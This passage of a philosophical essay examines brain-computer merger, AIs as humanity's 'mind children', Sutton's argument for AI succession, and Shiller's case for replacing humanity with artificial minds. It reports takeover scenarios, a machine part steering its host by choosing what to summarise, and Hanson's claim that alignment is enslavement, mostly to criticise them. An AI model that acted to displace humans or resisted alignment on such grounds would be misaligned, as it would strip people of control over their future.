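The best implant is therefore slightly faster than a hand on a mouse. That helps someone who cannot move their hands a great deal, but it does not give an able-bodied person a wider channel to a computer. Arbaugh had reached 9.51 bits per second by July 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, and the record is only 19% higher. Musk's megabit per second would be 88,000 times faster than the record.

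In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics claims a much higher figure for its device, more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed. That figure describes the hardware's capacity, not how fast a patient can communicate.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million to decode brain activity with another method, ultrasound, and OpenAI has invested in it directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). Ultrasound can track blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. This could spare people surgery, but it seems unlikely to reach the speeds Musk wants because blood flow changes much more slowly than neurons fire.

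These figures measure how quickly a device can read signals from the brain. Merger would also require machines to write thoughts into the brain, in far more detail than anything in these trials.

### Who would set the goals?

Arbaugh's implant gives him more control over his life, and he still chooses his own chess moves. The merger Kurzweil describes would go further, because the machine would also do the thinking.

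Suppose a woman's brain contributes 1 unit of thought, and her machine part also starts at 1 unit but doubles every year. After n years, her biological share of the total is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). That share falls from a half at the start to 1 in 33 after five years and 1 in 1,025 after ten, even though her brain works as well as it ever did.

After 40 years her share would be about one in a trillion. If her heart then stopped, a believer in psychological theories of identity could say she had barely lost anything, while a believer in bodily theories would say she had died. Merger can therefore postpone the question that uploading raises, but cannot avoid that question unless her body lives forever.

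Humans who merge with AI might still set its goals even if they do only a small share of the thinking. Musk suggests that humans could be AI's "source of will". He compares them to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and appetite. The cortex, which handles planning and reasoning, is much more intelligent, but it is used mostly to try to satisfy the limbic system's drives. Musk says a benign AI might likewise simply try to keep human limbic systems happy.

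Musk's comparison shows that a cleverer system can serve a simpler one, but not that an AI would serve the brain it is connected to. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and a person whose cortex ignored hunger and fear would not have lived long. An AI and a brain have no such shared history. Musk's picture of the brain is also too simple, since emotion and reasoning share many circuits and what people want depends partly on what they understand.

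A closer comparison is a company's owner, who does far less thinking than her employees but can direct them as long as she can find out what they are doing and dismiss them. In the illustration, the woman's brain could check all of her machine part's work at first, but only one unit in 1,024 after ten years. For the rest, it would depend on summaries that the machine part wrote, so the machine part could steer her by choosing what to mention.

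Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. If these are examples of merging, it has so far reduced people's agency to some degree.

Merging with a machine preserves a person's agency only if the machine part already pursues her goals, and a separate AI assistant would have to meet the same condition. Merging could make a failure harder to spot, because she might not be able to tell the machine's suggestions from her own ideas. A follower of Kurzweil could answer that the machine part is as much her as her brain is, so no outsider is steering her. But the connection alone cannot make it part of her, because then anyone who wired a machine into her head could make its aims her own.

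### The objection from chess

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that humans and AI will not merge by default. He argues that people have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. Merging with AI would be harder, because it would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear whose brain it was.

He also argues that merged humans would not stay competitive with AIs. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects a similar period for other kinds of thinking, which would end before anyone knew how to merge. A few eccentric rich people might merge later, but they would be almost as far behind the AIs as everyone else.

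Musk's "source of will" could answer this, though he did not offer it for that purpose. The rules of chess fix the aim of the game, so a player can contribute only skill. Outside chess, someone has to decide what is worth doing, and a person could do that even if the machine made every plan.

This reply preserves a role for humans but gives little support to merger, because a person can give goals to a separate AI without surgery. That role also would not help merged humans compete with AIs that do not have to wait for a human. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that humans will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an accelerated fusion with machines. If Alexander is right about the window, fusion would come too late to preserve that grasp.

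### Competition among enhanced minds

Even if enhanced humans could keep up, competition might change what they were. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that nothing guarantees that evolution will favour what people value. Humour, music, play and love may have spread among our ancestors because they helped them survive and find partners. Minds that can edit themselves would live under different conditions, in which those traits could become a disadvantage.

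In one of his scenarios, people rent mental abilities as they need them. Someone who can rent an arithmetic module does not need to know arithmetic. She can rent another to put her thoughts into words, and eventually one that examines her goals and runs her life accordingly. If specialised modules are more efficient and are not conscious, people who outsource the most will outcompete those who still think for themselves. The economy could then grow more sophisticated while fewer and fewer of its parts had any experience.

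The Nation's essayist thinks that outsourcing has already begun. When he asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how common the practice is, since many could have been thinking of the same classmate.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, treats our inability to outsource thought as one of several limits that protect human nature now but that technology could remove. He compares the danger to Spiegelman's monsters, which the biologist Sol Spiegelman produced in the 1960s by letting a virus's genetic material copy itself in test tubes. The shortest strands copied fastest. After 74 rounds, the strands had shrunk from about 4,500 chemical units to 218, losing everything not needed for copying.

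How far the comparison holds depends on whether slower competitors die out or only fall behind. Suppose two groups of enhanced minds start out equally rich. One reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on music and friendship and its wealth grows by 9%. After 250 years the second group has only about 9% of the total wealth, but it is far richer than when it began. It disappears only if the first group takes its resources or drives up the price of what it needs to live.

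Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could tax or restrain minds that had given up everything we value. He thought it might have to exist before such minds became dominant. This would give some authority lasting power over everyone, which may be hard to accept for people who want to merge with machines to keep control of their own lives.

### Doubts about radical enhancement

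The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement even without competition. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defines it as raising important human abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He does not object to modest improvements, but he thinks much of what we value depends on our being human, so experiences that would be wonderful for a posthuman may not be worth having for us. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he adds that people care about achievements partly because they can imagine themselves making a similar effort. We admire the winner of a marathon in a way we do not admire a machine that could cover the distance faster.

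Transhumanists can reply that children do not understand adult pleasures either, and are not worse off for growing up. Agar's argument is strongest against someone who wants to become posthuman for the sake of things they care about today, but it gives someone who is already posthuman no reason to regret the change.

Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, doubts that the person would survive merger. In *Artificial You* (2019) she warns that chips might not support consciousness, so using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for it could end the person's conscious experience. She also finds a tension in Kurzweil's belief that a person is a pattern of information. Radical enhancement changes the pattern, and his theory doesn't specify how much it can change before the result is a different person. Someone who holds a psychological theory of identity could therefore welcome uploading,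 which preserves the pattern without the body, and still fear merger, which alters the pattern even though the body remains for a time.

### Can small steps end a species without a loss?

Altman remarked in 2017 that gradual processes are hard to notice. In a slow merger, people would choose a better memory one year and a faster way of reading the next, without having to choose between being human and being posthuman. If each step left everyone better off, it seems that the whole series must have too, even if biologists would no longer class anyone as *Homo sapiens*.

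Our species descended from earlier ones without harming anyone, which suggests that terminal extinction could also happen without a victim if people altered themselves and their children just as gradually.

But the argument assumes that people judge every step by the same standard. Suppose that each upgrade makes a violinist much better at her job and reduces her love of music by 5%. Each time, she compares herself with who she was before the last upgrade and judges the change worthwhile. After 50 upgrades, she has about 8% of her original love of music left. If somebody had offered her all 50 together at the start, she might have refused.

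People's values also change without technology, and most adults do not mourn the things they loved at six, so a change of values is not always a loss. It matters whether the violinist would have approved of the result if she had understood it beforehand, and whether her tastes changed through experience and reflection or because of how a company designed its product.

The argument also treats each choice as if it affected only the person who made it. Many people might prefer a world in which nobody had upgraded, but would rather upgrade than be left behind. Once others begin to upgrade, these people have good reason to follow, and they all end up in a world they like less than the one they started in. Kurzweil has said that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", according to The Nation. Altman wrote that the process probably cannot be stopped.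 If they are right, a person can still refuse an upgrade, but she cannot prevent other people's upgrades from putting her at a disadvantage.

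## Artificial minds built from scratch as humanity's offspring

Unlike an upload or a merged person, an AI built from scratch does not begin as a particular human. Some people still call such machines humanity's children because humans make them, they learn from human culture, they may come to resemble us, or we can bring them up much as we bring up children. Whether any of these ties is strong enough matters because most parents hope their children will outlive them and inherit what they own, but do not want a thief to take it.

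### The mind children of Moravec and Minsky

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison of artificial minds to children famous in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit genes from their parents and also inherit culture, the growing stock of information that humans keep in their heads, in libraries and in computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Moravec predicted that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

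On this account, machines are our heirs because they carry on our culture. Moravec also compared the simple machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's constant attention. Yet he wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which implies that machines would seize our place rather than inherit it.

How much the machines resemble humanity's children depends largely on which parts of culture they carry on. A robot needs metallurgy and mathematics to build another robot, but not kindness or a taste for music. In 1988 Moravec accepted that an intelligent robot might be inhuman in its mental details. According to The Futurist (1999), he later said that the machines would learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Sharing these would make them much more like children, but it does not follow from his account of how culture passes to machines.

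The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky borrowed Moravec's phrase. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered that they will, "but they will be our children". Most of his essay is about people who want longer lives. They would replace their worn-out organs, then add to their brains, and finally replace their brains altogether, turning themselves into machines. Minsky therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

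That is reasonable for someone who has replaced her own brain piece by piece, since no one else is involved. It is less reasonable for the other mind-children in the essay, which engineers would design to think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute might seem as long as a year to them. Minsky asks what these minds should know, how many there should be and who should decide their attributes, but he doesn't answer. He calls both kinds of machine our children, which makes the second kind sound as familiar as the first.

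In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, the political scientist Charles Rubin thinks there would be a complete break between humans and Moravec's machines. He compares us with a distant, lemur-like ancestor that could not have imagined a good human life. We probably share far more with that animal than the machines would share with us. Rubin concludes that we cannot count on the machines to keep any human motive, including love and curiosity. But the lemur-like animal is still our ancestor, so the machines could be unrecognisable to us and still be our descendants. Descent alone is therefore no reason to expect that we would like them.

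### Sutton's argument for AI succession

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
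2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. So far this is only a forecast. It rests on four premises, all of which he called "clear and sure to happen". Calling succession inevitable requires that much confidence, because if each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were.

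The first premise is true today, but governments can stop something without sharing a view of the world. In 1987, countries that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would probably be harder to restrain, because it is worth much more to whoever builds it.

Sutton expects the second and third premises to take time to come true. He once put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

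The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a discussion with Sutton in which the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas challenged the thinking behind the fourth premise. He objected to equating intelligence with dominance, and it is true that the cleverest people rarely run their countries. But Sutton's view gains support from humans' dominance over gorillas, since a superintelligence might be further from us than we are from gorillas.

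Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion allows for augmented humans becoming dominant, so it does not show that AI built from scratch will replace humanity. It also does not imply that humans will disappear, since they could lose most of their power and still survive.

Sutton then turned from predicting what would happen to encouraging people to think positively about it, which required new reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, he said, and building one would be a great success. He also placed designed minds at the end of a series of cosmic stages that runs from dust through stars to life. Living things can copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it at will. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

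A later stage of the universe is not better just because it is later. Today's AI also fits his picture of design poorly, because engineers design the learning procedure but often cannot explain the abilities it produces.

Sutton has moved directly from forecast to recommendation on other occasions. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" but that we should not resist. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) presented AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and added that, if so, people should embrace it with courage and pride. But if something is inevitable, that is only a reason not to waste effort on preventing it. People sensibly postpone death and care how it happens, even though it is inevitable.

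Patel pressed him on this point, saying that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind to expect. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He had sounded more certain that June, when he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). In Shanghai in September, he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and was being stoked by people who benefit from that fear (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

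His wish for voluntary change is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If people do not agree on how to run the world, some will refuse to hand it over to artificial minds, so succession can be inevitable only if it happens without their consent.

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or regard them with horror as something alien, so he does not present their being our offspring as a matter of fact. If he is right, kinship cannot be a reason to welcome AIs, because people would call them offspring only after deciding to welcome them. Patel doubted that kinship would settle much anyway. He said that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

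### Descendants that leave the human system

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) defines descent in a way that does not depend on anyone's feelings. He argues that humans have never been purely biological. The technology of dairy farming, for example, changed human bodies by favouring people who could digest milk as adults. He therefore treats humanity as a network of people and their languages, laws, cities and machines, which he calls the Wide Human. Anything that depends on the network to function and contributes to it counts as a wide human, including a cow, a mobile phone or a toothbrush.

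Roden (2011) defines a wide human descendant as anything that results from a process of copying or production that happens to any part of this network, or to an earlier wide human descendant. The second condition means that an AI designed by another AI still descends from us, however long the chain becomes.

Bostrom defines posthumans by their greater capacities, but Roden defines them by their independence. On his disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant becomes posthuman when a technological change in its powers lets it act outside the human network, for purposes that humans did not set. He calls such beings feral, like horses that descend from animals people bred and rode but now find their own food and go where they like. An AI that ran its own factories and set its own aims would have disconnected, but a brilliant AI that still relied on human power stations and did what its owners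 wanted would not have.

Roden's definition of a descendant is broad. A machine that killed everyone and turned the planet into paperclips would qualify, as long as humans had built it or built whatever built it, so a descendant in his sense could also be a stranger that had taken over. He accepts this because he means his definition to be neutral about whether posthumans would be good or bad. He also doubts that anyone could judge this before posthumans exist, and concludes that we have an interest in making them or becoming them. Doing so is risky, since people who dislike the result may not be able to reverse it.

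### Llamas, apes and human text

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, uses a stricter idea of descent to argue against successionism, the view that AI built from scratch should or may take humanity's place. She has no complaint about humans descending from apes, but she imagines a different case in which apes raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over the planet. She thinks the llamas would not be the apes' heirs, and that AI successors would be in the same position.

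Panickssery starts from a preference for her own kind, not from the claim that only biological humans can have value, which she agrees would be hard to defend. She would not let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter and kinder people, and she feels the same about humanity. She can accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the one before and approves of the next. She even thinks it might be fine for faithful uploads of her family to evolve at high speed inside a computer, as long as every individual along the way lived a full life. She therefore values an unbroken chain of individuals, whatever their bodies are made of.

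A successionist can answer that people have other inborn preferences that they try to overcome, such as the wish to hurt their opponents. The llama story combines two objections, that the llamas are not related to the apes and that they sterilise the apes without asking. It would also have been wrong for the apes' own children to sterilise them. If a disease had wiped out the apes and the llamas had later moved into the empty forests, the extinction would still be sad, but the llamas would have done nothing wrong.

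Sutton suggested to Patel that we might be like Neanderthals who give rise to *Homo sapiens*. But the Neanderthals are a better example of replacement by relatives than of having children. They were mostly a separate branch of the human family, and *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory and replaced them, much as in the llama story. Most people outside Africa now get only about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

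Panickssery's llamas learned nothing from the apes, whereas today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a text and adjusts its settings to reduce its errors, so it picks up our languages, jokes, arguments and stories. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that such learning makes AIs "literally our descendants". He defines genes as whatever shapes the behaviour of a being and its descendants, and says that by this definition most human genes have been in culture for at least 10,000 years. He argues that we are giving AIs our love, laughter, art and law, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.

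By this definition, though, an invader who wiped out a village and went on singing its songs would be carrying on the villagers' genes. Hanson also compares AIs with people who settle in space. He says it makes no sense for people on Earth, before anyone has left, to resent descendants who will live elsewhere. He grants an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. With AI, that exception covers almost everyone, because almost everyone's biological grandchildren would be at a disadvantage against superintelligent machines.

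It is unclear whether a model that learns about human values comes to hold them. Human writing includes the words of saints and murderers, and a model has to learn to predict both. Developers then use further training to encourage one sort of character, but a historian can understand a murderer's diary without sharing his aims, and a model might understand human values in the same way. Training on human text does pass on culture, but a culture can outlive the people who made it. Babylonian scribes went on copying Sumerian texts for many centuries after people had stopped speaking Sumerian at home.

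Sutton expects even this tie to weaken. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he argued that reliance on human knowledge eventually holds AI back. Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience. Later robots would not need to study the internet, because engineers could copy an earlier robot and let it keep learning. If Sutton is right about the technology, Hanson's case for calling the machines our descendants is weaker. A robot would still pick up some human culture if it learned by living among people, as a child does, but very little if it learned in a mine or on the Moon.

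### Danaher's artificial offspring

The philosopher John Danaher thinks resemblance matters more than descent. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he builds on Samuel Scheffler's claim that our lives draw much of their meaning from the people who will live after us, but argues that these successors need not be human. He says we have reason to pursue whatever makes it more likely that human-like beings will continue after us. Because he thinks artificial offspring would do this better than biological children alone, he concludes that we have reason to create them.

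Danaher uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings that perceive the world roughly as we do and care about similar things, but are less frail. They would not need a childhood or a bond with a parent. They could carry on our science and art without falling ill, and could travel between the stars without air or water. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them, and their makers could spare them some kinds of pain. His main point, however, is that we would find more meaning in our own lives if we expected them to exist.

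Danaher tests the idea with a variation on one of Scheffler's thought experiments. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and a meteor will destroy them all 30 days after you die. He expects you to feel about as much despair as you would if they were human. Many readers may well be upset, but that would show only that they cared about the androids. People would also be upset to learn that every elephant was about to die, even though they do not regard elephants as a substitute for grandchildren.

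Danaher responds to doubts about machine consciousness by arguing that we can infer consciousness only from behaviour, even in our own children. But a child also has the same kind of brain as its parents, which is evidence about its experience that we would not have for a robot.

Danaher's argument gives little support to the successors Sutton envisions. He wants offspring whose abilities are within the human range or slightly beyond it, because he fears much greater minds would stop caring about our projects. He also says people could keep having biological children too. The table shows which ties each candidate would have to its predecessors.

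| Candidate | Did its predecessors make it? | Did it learn their culture? | Does it resemble them? | Did they bring it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Panickssery's llamas | Only by breeding them | No | Only in being intelligent | As livestock |
| AI that learns mostly from human text | Yes | Yes | In how it writes | Through training |
| AI that learns mostly from its own experience | Yes | Only what it meets | Not necessarily | Depends on where it learns |
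| Danaher's artificial offspring | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less frail | Not required |

### Successors as insurance against extinction

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more modest proposal in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not want machines to replace a flourishing humanity. But because a pandemic or runaway climate change might kill everyone, they suggest preparing humanoid AI successors that could then inherit and preserve some of what we value.

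In a published reply, a critic agrees that failing to plan for the worst case would be irresponsible, but argues that the plan may fail if AI causes the extinction. A rogue superintelligence could prevent the successors from ever starting up. Lavazza and Vilaça say that a network of successors might already be in place and strong enough to resist it. The critic answers that AI powerful enough to protect the successors should also be able to protect humans. Lavazza and Vilaça also say that a rogue AI might not try to interfere, but a plan that works only if the rogue AI allows it offers poor protection.

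Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the AI that destroyed us might itself be a tolerable successor. The critic thinks this is unlikely, because in the usual scenarios such an AI is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly chosen goal. For example, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Such a system would have few of the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

Building artificial successors as insurance against human extinction could also cause that extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the coming centuries without successors, and that if it died out, there would be a 50% chance that good successors were ready to take over. The chance that either humans or good successors survive is then 90%. But if the project to build them has a 15% chance of producing a rogue AI that destroys both, the figure falls to 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%, which is worse than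 the 80% without the project. With these numbers, the project is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 11%, and only for someone who thinks the successors would be as good as surviving humans.

### Bringing up a machine

A good upbringing might reduce that risk. Patel compared training an AI to raising children. He said sensible parents teach their son to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning his career in detail. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but thought parents could still give their children a good education.

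In Quillette, Hanson rejects much of what AI developers do to instil values in AIs. He describes attempts to make them fully "aligned" as permanent enslavement or mind control, and wants our artificial descendants to be free to choose what they become. But he calls them descendants because they carry on human values, which they might use that freedom to abandon.

Sutton would rather change the world in which AIs grow up than change the AIs. According to NUS News, he said that people brought up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and that he wants a world in which AIs see cooperation as natural. This might work while humans and AIs have something to offer each other. But his own fourth premise is that the more intelligent party gains power over time, so humans might eventually have nothing left to offer. Elderly parents are often in that position, and their grown-up children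 look after them anyway out of love. An AI that had learned only that cooperation is in its interest would not have that reason to look after humans.

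## The argument that successors would live better lives

An artificial mind that was no relation of ours might still have a better life than any human. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once people can create such minds, they should let their own species die out and leave its resources to them. His argument has seven steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness.
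2. It will be fairly easy to spare these minds the afflictions that evolution left in humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Artificial minds could therefore live much better lives than humans do.
4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial minds more efficiently.
5. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
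6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to living people would be comparatively low.
7. Once artificial minds can live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, humanity should therefore bring about its own extinction and devote its resources to them. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build such minds and focuses on what would follow. He draws on procreative beneficence, a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for human parents. Under this principle, parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference whether that child is made of silicon or whether anyone gave birth to it. He prefers his own principle because it covers every later generation, and a lasting utopia would keep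 producing benefits.

### From not harming future people to benefiting them

Most people think it wrong to make ourselves slightly better off by making future generations far worse off. Shiller gives the example of global warming. A decision to keep polluting would change who met whom and when they had children, so many of the people who later suffered would not have existed without it. The decision still seems wrong, even though these people might have lives worth living and could not say they would have been better off without it.

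Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm should also accept a duty to benefit, because no good principle separates them. He finds the distinction between doing harm and allowing people to have less good lives highly suspect. The distinction between lowering someone's well-being and failing to raise it doesn't apply here, because a choice that determines who will exist does not raise or lower any particular person's well-being. In such a choice, the duty not to harm can only be a duty not to choose a future with less well-being over one with more, which is already a duty to choose the better future.

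He adds that almost every policy with effects far into the future will harm some people and help others. If only the harms counted, hardly any such policy would be permissible, so the benefits must count too. This is true, but it shows only that benefits can make up for harms. A town can weigh the journeys a new bridge would save against the damage of building it, without having a duty to build every bridge that would save journeys.

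### Shiller's limits and replies

Shiller favors human extinction and replacement by artificial offspring, but he does not defend forcing the change on living people. Nobody would have to commit suicide. One generation might have only artificial children, or each generation might be much smaller than the last. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. He would not ban natural children, since a right to reproductive autonomy may leave that choice to each person. He also does not call replacement a duty. Humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on, but replacing itself would be "the good and decent thing".

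These limits must come from rights and the interests of living people. The aim of making the future as good as possible cannot explain why parents may have natural children, because every such child would use resources that artificial minds could use better.

One objection is that people benefit from imperfection. They value what they achieve with difficulty, and a being that got whatever it wanted might be happy but have a meaningless life. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave humans exactly the right ones. Parents do not teach their children to waste money so that financial stability will mean more to them later. If a limited lifespan, failed romances or even a gambling problem made artificial lives better, engineers could include them.

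Shiller argues that creating successors from scratch would probably be easier than perfecting humans through medicine and genetics, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space. The second point matters more, because it would hold however good human lives became.

Humans might also be worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller replies that engineers could create artificial minds far more varied than humans, and that humans have greatly reduced the diversity of nature. He also questions whether it is fair to create worse-off beings to add variety. He says that if the human species does have value of its own, a token number of people in small communities would preserve that value. This concession changes his thesis considerably, because the population of *Homo sapiens*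 would then collapse but the species would avoid terminal extinction.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, and he identifies three objections they could make. First, they might hold that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know we had made one. He calls this position very reasonable but precarious, since better science could undermine it. Second, they might hold that humans have some value that artificial minds could not replace. Naturalness is the obvious candidate, but he thinks it arbitrary to treat it as a chief virtue, and he attributes much of our attachment to the species to bias. Third, they might hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view.

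### A world with 1,000 units of resources

The answer depends heavily on how we add up welfare. For example, suppose a small world has 1,000 units of resources. A human uses 10 units and has a welfare of 50, while an artificial mind uses 1 unit and has a welfare of 80.

| Future | Humans | Artificial minds | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |
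| All artificial | 0 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Ten humans kept | 10 | 900 | 72,500 | 79.7 |

On the total view, the best future is the one with the most welfare, so all the humans should be replaced. Each human who remains adds 50 to the total but takes the place of ten artificial minds with a combined welfare of 800. Perfecting the humans would not change this conclusion, because 100 humans with a welfare of 80 each would have a total of only 8,000, compared with 80,000 for the 1,000 artificial minds that could replace them.

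The average view also ranks the all-artificial future first, but only slightly ahead of keeping ten humans. The two views disagree if artificial lives are worse than human ones. A thousand artificial minds with a welfare of 6 each would have a total of 6,000, more than the humans' 5,000, but a far lower average. This is a version of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Shiller's thesis avoids this conclusion because he recommends replacement only when the artificial lives would be significantly better.

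Giving priority to the worse off still favors the artificial minds. In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) considers a version of this view that adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that extra welfare counts for less the more someone already has. In the example, the hundred humans would score about 707 and the thousand artificial minds about 8,944, because each artificial mind is better off than a human and there are ten times as many of them.

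On a person-affecting view, one future is better than another only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If the 100 humans have not been born, replacing them harms nobody, but the artificial minds do not gain either, because they would otherwise not have existed. If the humans are alive now and would suffer from the change, the change is worse for them.

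On strict person-affecting views, the all-human and all-artificial futures cannot be equally good. Hong explains why with a case like this. Suppose the two futures were equally good, and engineers then raised one artificial mind's welfare from 80 to 90. The artificial future would now be better than before, and so better than the human one. But nobody is better off in it than they would have been in the human future, so on these views it cannot be better than the human one. The two futures must therefore be incomparable. This result blocks the claim that people should replace humanity, but gives no reason to keep humanity going.

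### Shulman and Bostrom on super-beneficiaries

In the example, an artificial mind gets 16 times as much welfare from each unit as a human does. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the real gap could be far larger. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings.

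In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could surpass humans. Some concern cost and speed. Software can copy itself as fast as people can supply computers, and it needs no housing or medical care. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware might also let a digital mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

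Successors could also be happier than humans. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains and never became boring.

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could produce it with almost no resources. For example, they might design a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers count only reasonable wishes, or wishes that a person endorses on reflection, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such requirements. Still, anyone who does not think a galaxy full of these contented minds would be a great improvement has reason to doubt either this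 theory of well-being or the goal of producing as much well-being as possible.

David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that rapid copying does not belong on the list, because it would make digital minds numerous but not better at turning resources into well-being. He also suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That would be no problem if pleasure were all that mattered, but on some theories a good life needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and other goods.

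### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom grant that a simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, but they do not conclude that humans should disappear. They suggest that giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans the other 0.01% would be almost as good by the utilitarian standard. This split might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be 100 times as much as all of humanity has today.

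Mathers notes that they never explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably they expect extra wealth to do very rich people little good, but Bostrom has also suggested that future technology might give humans expensive new ways to become much happier. Even if the figure is wrong, the proposal only requires that humans be well off, even if far less satisfied than they could be, and that digital minds barely notice the resources they give up.

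Existing welfare rules could make such a division hard to maintain. If digital minds multiplied quickly and had the same right to a basic income as humans, an equal payment might have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get. Humans could likewise receive more because they cost more to keep alive. But Shulman and Bostrom's worry still applies if officials try to do the most good with each payment, because a sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

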